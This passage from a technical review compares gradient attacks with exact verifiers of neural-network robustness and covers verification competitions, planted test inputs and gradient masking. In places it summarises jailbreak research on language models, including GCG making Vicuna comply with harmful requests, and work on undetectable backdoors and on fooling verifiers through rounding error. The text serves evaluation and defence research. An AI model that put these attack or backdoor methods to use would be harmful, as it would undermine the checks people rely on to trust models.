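Because longer vectors allow more combinations, the minimum cannot rise as r increases. If n is the total number of inputs and ReLUs, the problem becomes equivalent to a convex semidefinite program at r = n + 1. Even for an MNIST network with 200 ReLUs, that program uses a matrix with about a million entries. With r = 10, the low-rank problem has only about 10,000 variables.

The margin that a local solver reports for the low-rank problem is not a certificate. It may be above the problem's global minimum, and the relaxed point may not correspond to any real input, so it bounds the true minimum from neither side. The solver also returns multipliers, one for each constraint, and Chiu and Zhang obtain the proof from these:

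lowest margin ≥ c + R² · min{0, λ}.

Here c is one of the multipliers, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that combines the multipliers with the network's weights. R² is a limit on the total squared length of the vectors, chosen large enough not to exclude the solution. The inequality holds for any multipliers with the correct signs, so if c = 0.3, λ = −0.001 and R² = 100, the margin is at least 0.2 whether or not the solver has converged.

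Good multipliers do not always exist, because the equations that define them can break down where constraints meet. Chiu and Zhang prove that a stationary point has exactly one set of multipliers if every ReLU's input vector has a nonzero first coordinate and at least one other nonzero coordinate. Optimisation researchers call such a condition a constraint qualification. If the point is also the global minimum and r is large enough, the multipliers give a bound equal to that minimum.

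If the point is stationary but not the global minimum, λ is negative. The method then adds a coordinate, initially zero, to every vector. This turns the stationary point into a saddle point, and the solver can descend further by moving along λ's eigenvector. In the experiments, vectors with 10 or fewer coordinates were enough to make the bound nearly equal to the relaxed minimum. A general guarantee may need a number of coordinates proportional to √n.

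The guarantee also assumes that the search doesn't get stuck at the corner of a ReLU, where the constraint qualification fails. Chiu and Zhang compare this to the assumption behind training ReLU networks by gradient descent. If the assumption is false, the solver may stall and the bound may be too low to prove anything, but a positive bound is still a proof. When the guarantee's assumptions hold, the relaxation can be solved in polynomial time. This does not contradict the NP-hardness of verification, because the relaxed minimum can be negative even if the network is robust.

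Chiu and Zhang tested the method on small MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. On an adversarially trained one, with changes of Euclidean length up to 1, PGD found no adversarial input for 77.4% of 1,000 images. The best linear relaxation certified 20.9%, α,β-CROWN certified 67.2% with a limit of 300 seconds, and their method certified 76.2%. They ran everything on a laptop, but α,β-CROWN benefits greatly from powerful graphics processors, so it might have certified more on other hardware.

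At least 762 of the 774 images that survived PGD were therefore robust. The robustness of the other 12 is unknown. When Chiu and Zhang allowed changes of length 1.5, 471 images survived PGD and their method certified 411, leaving 60 undecided. On a normally trained network with changes of up to 0.7, 104 images were undecided.

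## Gradient attacks compared with exact verifiers

When PGD finds no adversarial input and a relaxation gives no proof, the image stays undecided. A complete verifier can decide it given enough time, so researchers can use one to measure how often a gradient attack misses an adversarial input that exists. They run the attack and the verifier on the same images with the same limit ε. The attack's detection rate is the share of images with an adversarial input for which the attack finds one. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) made this comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

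### Turning a ReLU into a yes-or-no choice

Tjeng and colleagues write the search for an adversarial input as a mixed-integer program, a list of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose software can solve many such programs exactly. Most of a ReLU network is already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Suppose the input z of the ReLU y = max(0, z) lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. They add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

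y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, then y must equal 0, so the ReLU is off. If a = 1, then y must equal z, so it is on. Every solution therefore corresponds to a real run of the network. If the program has no solution, the network is robust.

The solver first lets each *a* take fractional values, which turns the four conditions into the triangle relaxation. It then closes the gap by branch and bound, fixing one *a* at a time to 0 or 1.

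A ReLU that cannot switch within the permitted region needs no such variable. In one MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, an average of only 312 could switch when ε was 0.1. In a smaller network, the solver settled more than 95% of the images without fixing any variables.

Completeness still depends on the time available. Tjeng and colleagues stopped the solver after 20 minutes per image. On the smaller network, the commercial solver Gurobi decided every image within that limit, but the free solver GLPK left almost 4% undecided and found adversarial inputs for fewer images than PGD did.

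### Detection rates on MNIST

The clearest results come from four networks, each with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 units. Each was trained for a different ε with a certified training method, which lowers an upper bound on the worst loss in the permitted region. For all four networks, the verifier determined whether each of the 10,000 test images had an adversarial input in that region.

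Tjeng and colleagues' error rates include the images each network gets wrong before any attack. Those images don't test PGD's ability to search, so the last two columns below, calculated from the published error rates, leave them out of the count of adversarial inputs. All figures are percentages.

| ε | Wrong without attack | Wrong under PGD | Wrong in the worst case (exact) | PGD's detection rate | Images surviving PGD that have an adversarial input |
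|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 89 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 82 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 79 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 57 | 16 |

At ε = 0.4, the network misclassified 2,613 images without any perturbation. PGD found adversarial inputs for another 1,309, and the verifier found them for 976 more, so PGD caught 1,309 out of 2,285. PGD found none for 6,078 images, but about one in six of those had an adversarial input. At ε = 0.1, PGD found none for 9,589 images, and 27 of those had one, or about one in 355.

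The share of survivors with an adversarial input grows much faster than PGD's miss rate, which rises only from 11% to 43%, because adversarial inputs are also far more common at the larger limit. They exist for 31% of the correctly classified images at 0.4, compared with 2.5% at 0.1. A failed attack is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness on the more fragile network.

A limit of 0.4 is extreme, since pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.5 would let an attacker turn any digit into uniform grey. The attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. Tjeng and colleagues call PGD a strong attack, but they don't report the number of steps or the step size used for these figures. Their verifier found an adversarial input for every image on which PGD did, as expected if both programs worked properly.

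### Where the misses occur

In an appendix, Tjeng and colleagues sort the vulnerable images by the size of the smallest change that makes the network fail, then count how often PGD succeeds from a single random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeds when a small change is enough, but its success rate drops sharply as the smallest change approaches ε. Most misses therefore involve images whose nearest adversarial input is just inside the permitted region. PGD also does better on networks trained for smaller limits, even on images that need the same smallest change, as long as that change is well below the limit.

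Tjeng and colleagues reason that fewer of PGD's starting points should lead to an adversarial input when the nearest one is further from the original input. They point out that someone could therefore train a network whose adversarial inputs lie mostly near the perturbation limit, and it would look robust under PGD when it isn't.

These results do not show how much restarts would help. If starting points in half of the region lead to an adversarial input, ten independent starts will all miss it about once in a thousand attempts. If only a thousandth of the region does, all ten will miss it 99% of the time. A detection rate averaged over many images does not show how many images fall into each case.

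Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at individual misses in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They used ten MNIST digits and a network with fewer than 100 hidden units. For each digit and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack to find a small change that produced that label. They then used the verifier Reluplex to check whether a smaller change would also produce it, repeating the check over a narrower range each time until they had the smallest change to within a fixed precision.

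Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 tasks on an ordinary network and 81 on an adversarially trained one. For the tasks that finished, the table gives the average change in the pixel that changed most.

| | Carlini–Wagner attack | Smallest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.211 | 0.193 |

On both networks, the exact distance to the nearest adversarial input was on average about 12% smaller than the distance the attack found. This helps explain why misses cluster near the limit, ε. Suppose an image's nearest adversarial input is 0.193 away and the attack finds one at 0.211. The attack succeeds if ε is 0.25, but if ε is 0.2 it finds nothing, even though an adversarial input exists.

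Carlini and colleagues traced the gap to local minima. When they moved the starting point slightly towards the nearest adversarial input, gradient descent found it. Moving the starting point in random directions hardly improved the results. The attack also tended to do badly on the same digits for several target labels, because descent initially moved away from the best solution. Since these failures are correlated, ten failed restarts can provide much less evidence than ten independent tests.

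They nevertheless interpret their results as support for the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that attacks using only gradients are close to optimal. The evidence on average distances suggests this, at least for a tiny network. But a small error in the distance can reverse the verdict on whether an adversarial input exists within a fixed ε.

The exact distances also help to judge a defence. On the 35 tasks that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest change needed to fool the network from 0.039 to 0.165. No future attack can undo that improvement on these digits, whereas a rise in the distances found by an attack might only mean that the attack had become worse at finding small changes. But in seven of the 35 tasks, the adversarially trained network was easier to fool than the ordinary one.

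In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on an image of an eight for 200 steps from ten random starts, with ε = 0.1, and the network still classified it as an eight. A mixed-integer solver then found a perturbation within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

### Newer evidence from the verification competitions

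Exact verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and the annual verification competition now supplies many problems with known answers. The 2025 competition had 16 regular sets of problems and seven ranked programs (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 24 regular sets and 13 programs. α,β-CROWN won both years.

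According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN correctly decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 regular sets, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. It gave one incorrect answer and left the other 208 undecided.

One entrant, a deliberately simple program called SuperSimple, used only PGD to look for violations. On eight of the sets, SuperSimple took part and the leading verifiers decided every problem, so one can count the violations that PGD missed.

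| Problems | Violations that exist | Found by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 662 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 47 | 38 |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles written as networks) | 50 | 34 |
| Five other sets together | 68 | 68 |

In total, PGD found 802 of 827 violations (97%), but most of these were in safeNLP. On ACAS Xu, PGD missed about a fifth of the violations, although these networks have only five inputs. It missed about a third on the SAT ReLU problems, which encode 3-SAT formulas much as the NP-completeness proof does. SuperSimple also gave 14 incorrect answers on that set, but the organisers' counts do not show whether those were false proofs or invalid counterexamples.

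Ladner and colleagues do not give SuperSimple's PGD settings, so these rates describe one program within the competition's time limits. The rates also depend on which problems each set includes. The designers of several other sets ran PGD first and removed some or all of the problems on which it succeeded, which would make PGD look much worse there than on a random sample.

One benchmark of small vision transformers used a much longer attack to select its images. Its designers discarded every CIFAR-10 image on which PGD succeeded within 100 steps from any of 1,000 starting points, along with those that a simple method could prove robust, and kept 200 of the rest. α,β-CROWN, the winning entrant, proved 123 of these robust, and no entrant found a violation in any of the 200. This suggests that PGD with 1,000 restarts misses few violations on these networks, but α,β-CROWN reached no answer on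 the other 77 images. Another program, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 robust. The scoring could not expose a false claim because nobody had a counterexample, and the designers warn that the benchmark is a poor test of whether verifiers are sound.

SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, sometimes treats a failed search as proof, even though a failed search is not a certificate. It samples points across the permitted region, improves the promising ones with local and population-based search, and may report "holds" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound.

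The organisers credited SobolBox with 204 correct "holds" answers. All but one were for networks with two to five inputs, where a search can cover the region fairly densely. SobolBox made two errors, both on a set of image-generating networks with five inputs. Other programs found 12 violations there and SobolBox found ten, so it probably answered "holds" in the other two cases. It lost 300 points for the errors and earned 190 for its correct answers on that set.

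### Which networks get an exact answer

These detection rates exist only for networks that a verifier can handle, so they may not hold for other networks. Size is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. It left 77 of 200 images undecided on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

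Training affects verification time at least as much. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each, at ε = 0.1. The network with certified training had about 121 ReLUs that could switch between active and inactive, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. The adversarially trained network had about 546 such ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. The detection rates in the first table above come from four networks that all had certified training, which makes proofs easier.

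The table below shows how much the undecided images can affect the detection rates for their other networks. Where it gives a range, the range runs from the rate if every undecided image has an adversarial input to the rate if none does. The rates are again calculated from the published figures.

| Network | ε | ReLUs | Undecided (%) | PGD's detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 400 | 0 | 88 |
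| MNIST, fully connected, certified training | 0.1 | 500 | 16.45 | 28–72 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4,804 | 3.00 | 50–97 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 48,064 | 0.01 | 92–93 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 48,064 | 0.07 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified training | 2/255 | 6,244 | 0.36 | 82–85 |
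| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 8/255 | 107,496 | 0.31 | 77–82 |

The rates do not fall steadily as networks grow. At ε = 0.1, the large convolutional network has a slightly higher rate than the small ones in the first table, but at ε = 0.3 its rate is lower. There is therefore no consistent trend to extrapolate to networks too large to verify.

The network with 500 ReLUs was the hardest of the seven to decide. More than half of its ReLUs could switch between active and inactive, and the verifier could not rule out any of the nine wrong digits in advance, whereas on the large convolutional network it usually ruled out about seven. On the 500-ReLU network, PGD missed at least 28% of the adversarial inputs and may have missed many more. Leaving out images that are hard to verify makes PGD look better than it is if those images also tend to be hard to attack, but these figures are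 not enough to tell whether they do.

Altering a network can sometimes make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights in the 500-ReLU network to zero. This reduced the share of undecided inputs to 3.23% and hardly changed accuracy. However, the proofs certify only the altered network, not the original.

Recent networks with certified training are still hard to verify. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on six of them, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 problems undecided, about 5% overall and 14% on the worst network. The safeNLP problems concern language, but the verifier examines only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not a language model. The classifier reads a list of 30 numbers that a separate model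 produces from each sentence.

### When the verifier is wrong

Treating a verifier's answers as exact assumes that its arithmetic is exact, but computers round. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network adds up thousands of products, and different machines may add them in different orders. Rounding can therefore change the sign of a margin that is almost zero or make a verifier miscalculate its bounds.

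Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a complete verifier wrong in practice. They found inputs that a trained network misclassifies even though the verifier had declared it robust there. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed networks for which the verifier's answer was badly wrong. They could use the same weakness to hide a backdoor, a planted behaviour that a particular input triggers. A very small change to the weights defeated their construction, but they expected other constructions to be possible.

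For a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding should matter mainly where the margin is almost zero, so it probably has little effect on the detection rates above. Any effect would make PGD's calculated detection rate too high, because a false proof by Tjeng and colleagues would mean that both programs missed an adversarial input. Zombori and colleagues' result is a more serious concern for a network from an untrusted supplier.

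Verifiers can guard against rounding errors by widening their bounds. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say it does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Before 2026, the competition's organisers allowed counterexamples to exceed the input limits by a small tolerance, so one program's proof of a property and another's counterexample to it could both count as correct.

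Most of the competition's "holds" answers still lack an independent check. Verifiers do not have to supply a proof that others can inspect, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. A "holds" answer normally stands unless another entrant produces a valid counterexample, so the organisers' check relies on a search that may miss one.

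## Known bad inputs planted to test the search

An exact verifier can show how often an attack misses adversarial inputs, but only on networks the verifier can decide. Another test works on networks of any size. A tester first makes sure that the permitted region contains an adversarial input, then runs the attack without using that knowledge. If the attack finds nothing, it was too weak, because the network is known not to be robust in that region.

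A search can find a planted adversarial input and still miss a real one, as the one-input spike network shows. The network's margin is 1 + 0.2x − 30t(x), and a gradient search from 0 never reaches the violation at 0.85. A tester who doesn't know about that violation could plant an adversarial input at −1 by subtracting 10 · ReLU(−x − 0.9) from the margin, which lowers the margin there from 0.8 to −0.2. A search from 0 would move left, find the planted input and pass the test, even though the same search misses the violation at 0.85 in the original network. If the tester had planted a second narrow spike at 0.5 instead, the search would have failed the test, and the tester would have known not to rely on it.

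### Replacing the last layer of a defended classifier

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to check published defences, which are methods meant to make a network robust. Researchers who propose a defence usually attack it themselves and report how many images the network still classifies correctly. The test checks whether their attack could have found an adversarial input if there had been one.

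The test replaces only the last layer of the defended classifier, which converts the network's internal features into class scores. For a given image, the tester draws random points from inside the permitted region and at least one point from its boundary. The tester then trains a new last layer with two classes, one for the image and the interior points, the other for any boundary points. If the training separates the two groups, each boundary point is an adversarial input for the new classifier, because it lies within the permitted region but is classified differently from the original image.

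Most of the same obstacles to the attack remain, including any gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless for finding adversarial inputs without removing those inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences. The original evaluations of eleven defences failed the test, while stronger attacks that break those defences passed it.

Failing the test discredits an evaluation, but it took the stronger attacks to show that the defence itself was useless. Passing shows that the attack can work through the defence's features to reach one kind of target. The original classifier may still not be robust, because its last layer, which users will rely on, may have adversarial inputs in smaller or harder-to-reach regions than the new one. Passing also means little if random guesses solve the altered problem, so a tester has to check that they rarely do.

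### One-in-a-million outputs from GPT-2

Planting bad inputs is easy in language models if a tester can run the model often enough. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) uses planted inputs to test two attacks on text, ARCA and GBDA. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can't move a prompt by a small amount along a gradient. ARCA changes one token at a time and uses gradients to choose promising replacements. GBDA runs gradient descent on a probability distribution over tokens, then draws real tokens from it.

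Carlini and colleagues first used both attacks to make chatbots produce toxic phrases, with up to 30 tokens of text chosen by the attacker. When this text came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, and in 61% on LLaMA. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded in 8% of cases and GBDA in 1%. Vicuna might have been robust, or the attacks might have been too weak to find the inputs that would make it fail.

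Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They took short passages from Wikipedia and ran GPT-2 with many different token sequences placed in front of each. After the word "Barack", for instance, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama". But if the text in front is "The first name [", it continues with a closing bracket. They chose rare outputs like this as targets, each produced by about one sequence in a million. The attack had to find any sequence that produced the target. The attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens, and they also ran the attacks with two, five and ten times as many.

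| Tokens the attacker controlled | Cases ARCA solved (%) | Cases GBDA solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Twice as many | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Five times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Ten times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 |

Every case had a solution, because brute force had found one. The attacks did badly even though solutions were plentiful. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens, and about 2,500 of them should solve a typical case. With 20 tokens, the number of solutions is around 10⁸⁸. Trying a million random two-token sequences would take many evaluations but no gradients, and it would succeed about 63% of the time, twice as often as ARCA did with 20 tokens.

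Carlini and colleagues concluded that the failure of these attacks was not evidence that Vicuna was robust. They built the test cases only on GPT-2, because brute force on larger models would have taken too much compute, and argued that an attack that fails on an easy model is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. However, the planted targets seem to have been harder than the toxic phrases, since ARCA solved 84% of the toxic cases on GPT-2 but only 11% of the planted ones. We therefore can't use the pass rates to estimate what share of Vicuna's weaknesses the attacks would have found.

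More direct evidence came from models that accept images as well as text. Mini GPT-4, for instance, converts an image into the kind of vectors that Vicuna normally receives for words. Because pixels can change by small amounts, Carlini and colleagues could use ordinary PGD, starting from a random image. The attack made all four tested models produce the intended toxic text every time. Some inputs can therefore make the language model misbehave, although the vectors from an image may not correspond to any possible text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed.

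About a month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a stronger attack, GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then tests many candidates on the model itself. GCG made a Vicuna model comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests and reproduce 88 of 100 chosen harmful strings exactly. GBDA could not make it reproduce any of the strings, so Vicuna had appeared resistant because the earlier attacks were weak.

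Part of the improvement came from choosing a better goal. For the harmful requests, Zou and colleagues aimed for a reply that began by agreeing to help, after which the model tended to continue. With the same goal, an older attack called AutoPrompt succeeded on 95 of the 100 requests, but it reproduced only 25 of the strings. A search can therefore fail because of a poor objective as well as a poor optimiser. For example, a careful solver missed nearly all the adversarial images because it was maximising cross-entropy.

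### Inputs trained to stay hidden

The GPT-2 test relies on finding rare inputs that already exist. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead train networks to have adversarial inputs that attacks can't find. They wanted to test verifiers, which usually run an attack first and attempt a proof only if the attack fails. If the attack found the planted input, the verifier would stop and its proof method would not be tested.

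A case from the 2023 verification competition motivated the use of planted bad inputs. One set of problems used vision transformers, and no entrant found a violation in any of them. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported that it had proved every property. These results later turned out to be unsound, but there had been no known violations to check them against.

The networks classify random lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers into two classes, with random labels. Zhou and colleagues choose a planted input x̂ for some of these lists before training. Each of its values differs from the original by between 98% and 100% of the limit ε, so x̂ lies next to a randomly chosen corner of the permitted box. The training loss then has two parts. In terms of the margin, the first is

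max{0, h(x̂) + 0.01},

averaged over the planted inputs. It pushes the network to misclassify x̂ but stops pushing once the wrong class leads by 0.01. The usual cross-entropy loss has no such cap and keeps increasing the lead, which makes the planted input easier to find. (The published formula takes the correct class's score at the original input instead of at x̂. This looks like a slip, since a violation depends on both scores at x̂.)

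The second part of the loss is adversarial training. In each pass through the data, PGD searches the permitted region around each example, and the network learns to correctly classify the point PGD finds. This conflicts with the first part, and Zhou and colleagues found that correcting the latest point often brought back errors at earlier ones. They therefore keep the 300 most recent perturbations for each example and train on all of them together.

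Both devices matter. Zhou and colleagues trained four small convolutional networks, each with ten planted inputs, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The table gives the range of the four networks' averages.

| Training method | Planted inputs that stayed hidden, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Capped margin, window of 300 | 5.8 to 10 |
| Capped margin, window of 100 | 3.6 to 8 |
| Capped margin, window of 10 or 1 | 0 |
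| No capped margin | 0 to 1.2 |

Zhou and colleagues planted 260 adversarial inputs across 26 networks with nine different designs. An input counts as hidden only if it survives attacks much stronger than those used in training. Training used PGD with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, while the final check used AutoAttack and PGD with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps per region. The final check found an adversarial input in 54 of the 260 regions, and the other 206 went into the benchmark.

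Each network also had ten regions with no planted input, 260 in all, and the same attacks found nothing in any of them. Verifiers have since proved some of these regions robust. The attacks therefore gave the same result on regions proved robust as on the 206 with a known violation.

The planted inputs are hard to find because very little of the space around them is adversarial. On one network with ε = 0.5, PGD started from the planted inputs and found correctly classified points an average of 0.00026 away, about 1/1,900 of the permitted change. On a transformer with ε = 0.2, the distance was 0.00073.

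### False proofs that planted inputs exposed

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per problem and found false proofs from three of them. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another branch-and-bound verifier, each reported proving robustness in all ten planted regions of two networks. Both networks used average pooling, which replaces each patch of an image by its mean. The two verifiers shared a software library that assumed the patches never overlapped and computed wrong bounds without warning when they did. Comparing the verifiers' answers would not have revealed the error, because both made it. The library's developers have fixed the bug.

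The 2023 version of Marabou made 29 false claims out of 30 on three other networks, two of them transformers. Its developers suspected a problem in how it worked with the solver Gurobi, but nobody established the cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither could run on the transformers.

For most of the planted regions, the verifiers found neither a proof nor a violation. But on two networks with sigmoid units, α,β-CROWN found adversarial inputs in an average of 65% of the planted regions by splitting up the input region and searching the parts. PGD had failed there after five million steps. One kind of search can find an input that another misses, and Zhou and colleagues recommend training new networks whenever a stronger attack appears.

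Zhou and colleagues' experiments with deliberate bugs show that an unsound verifier can pass SoundnessBench. They altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT so that each searched a smaller region than it should and used bounds that were too tight. On the four networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only when this error reached between 26% and 50%. An error of 3% would have excluded every planted input, since all of them lie within 2% of the limit. The verifiers probably ran out of time before they could complete a false proof, so smaller errors went unnoticed.

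The 2025 verification competition included a new version of SoundnessBench, with 50 problems that all had violations. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found a violation in every one. Its developers also designed the problem set, so the perfect score isn't independent evidence of how well it searches. NeuralSAT found violations in 30 problems and claimed to prove that 12 had none. CORA didn't find any violations and claimed to prove that 18 problems had none.

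Whether these 30 claims counted as errors depended on rounding. The organisers scored the results twice, first counting a violation only if it appeared exactly when they ran the network on their own computers. Under that rule, all 30 claims earned points as correct proofs. The second scoring allowed a tolerance of 0.000001, and each of the same claims lost 150 points. This suggests that α,β-CROWN's violations were so slight that they vanished on different hardware. The designers said that any claimed proof probably indicated a bug, but rounding may also be responsible when a violation is this small.

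A planted input therefore has to violate the property by enough to survive rounding, but not by so much that attacks find it. The 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe require a larger violation than before, because one within the tolerance of 0.0001 no longer overturns a claimed proof. Zhou and colleagues aimed for a lead of 0.01 in training, which is a hundred times that tolerance.

The SAT ReLU problems avoid this difficulty because each network is built from a logical formula with a known answer, which determines whether the network has a violation. They include 50 networks with no violation, so a program can't score well by assuming that one always exists. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 problems correctly. SobolBox, which sometimes treats a failed search as proof that no violation exists, found 10 of the 50 violations and gave 33 incorrect answers.

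### Backdoors that no efficient search can detect

Planted inputs are useful in these tests because the tester knows where they are. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a network can plant adversarial inputs that nobody else can detect in a practical amount of time. In their setup, a supplier trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key that lets the supplier change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly.

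Their first theorem applies to any network. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption on which much of internet security depends. If an outsider can run both the original network and the backdoored one on any inputs but can't see their weights, no polynomial-time method has more than a negligible chance of finding an input on which the two networks differ. This covers attacks that estimate gradients by comparing outputs at nearby points. If the original network is robust in some region, such an attack will almost certainly find no adversarial input there in the backdoored network, although the supplier can produce one at will. An outsider who could inspect the weights might notice the backdoor.

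The second theorem holds even against someone who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer networks. It applies to ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, and to networks that pass the input through fixed random cosine functions and train only the layer after them, a method called random Fourier features. It also relies on more specific assumptions. For the ReLU networks, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient method can detect a certain kind of sparse pattern in random data. For the Fourier networks, they assume that certain lattice problems, which cryptographers also use to build encryption, are hard to solve.

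Under these assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. This limits every efficient search, whether it uses gradients, curvature or a method not yet invented. A search that found adversarial inputs noticeably more often in backdoored networks than in clean ones would distinguish them. So if an efficient search usually finds nothing in the clean networks, it must usually find nothing in the backdoored ones either.

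A sound verifier never certifies a region that contains a backdoor input. If it is also efficient, it can almost never certify the corresponding regions of clean networks in the same family, even when those networks are robust there, because its certificates could otherwise be used to tell clean networks from backdoored ones.

NP-completeness implies only that some networks are hard to check. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to produce hard cases that look ordinary by planting a backdoor. Their theorems don't suggest that honest training creates such cases by accident, and the stronger theorem doesn't cover the deep trained networks in common use. The theorems also don't rule out that an exact verifier could find the backdoor if it ran for long enough.

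### Whether planted inputs resemble natural ones

Anyone who plants known bad inputs to test a search has to ask whether the planted inputs are as hard to find as the real ones. Software testers face the same question when they plant bugs in a program to see how many the reviewers catch.

The SoundnessBench inputs are almost certainly harder to find than most natural adversarial inputs. Zhou and colleagues trained the networks to hide them, then discarded every region where an attack succeeded. The attacks' detection rate on the remaining regions is therefore zero by design, and it doesn't show that PGD usually misses adversarial inputs. On MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues could check exactly, PGD found between 57% and 89% of the adversarial inputs that existed.

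The experiments with shorter windows suggest that adversarial inputs rarely become this well hidden by accident. When Zhou and colleagues trained on only the latest perturbation, as ordinary adversarial training does, their strong attacks succeeded in every planted region. This evidence is limited because the networks were tiny and the researchers counted only inputs whose locations they already knew. They would have missed any hidden inputs that training created elsewhere.

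The GPT-2 cases could be harder or easier than typical ones. They were harder for ARCA than the toxic phrases on the same model, but brute force can only supply targets that turn up within a practical number of tries. If only one prompt in a trillion produces a dangerous reply, a million random samples will almost never include such a prompt, and an attack that solved every one-in-a-million case might still miss it.

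Because of this uncertainty, a planted test is most informative when the attack misses inputs that should be easy to find, or finds inputs that should be hard. An attack may fail a very hard test and still work on ordinary networks, or pass an easy one and still miss unusual adversarial inputs. The test by Zimmermann and colleagues is probably easy, because a new last layer trained on a few random points is likely to have many adversarial inputs besides the planted one. The eleven failures are therefore stronger evidence against the evaluations concerned.

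## Image-classifier defences re-attacked after publication

The literature on defending image classifiers shows how a search performs on violations that nobody created to test it. Researchers report a new defence's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under their own attack. If a later attack on the same network succeeds on an image where the first attack failed, the first attack missed an adversarial input. Counting these images gives a lower bound on the number of misses, because the later attack may miss some adversarial inputs too.

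### How a defence can disable gradients

When local optimisation misses adversarial inputs, the cause is often gradient masking, where the inputs still exist but following the gradient no longer leads to them. Defensive distillation, a well-known example, masks gradients by saturating the network's outputs.

A classifier uses the softmax function to turn its scores into probabilities, by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1. Defensive distillation trains a network to copy another network's probabilities, dividing the scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. The network learns scores that are the right size after this division, but the finished network skips it, so the scores entering the softmax are far too large. With a temperature of 40, a gap of 5 between two scores during training becomes 200.

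With two classes and margin h, the gradient of the usual loss, log(1 + e⁻ʰ), is −∇h/(1 + eʰ). At h = 200, this divides the margin's gradient by about 10⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD does not move. If the attacker scales the scores back down by a factor of 40, the network's adversarial inputs stay the same, but the loss gradient becomes 0.0067 times the margin's and the search proceeds normally.

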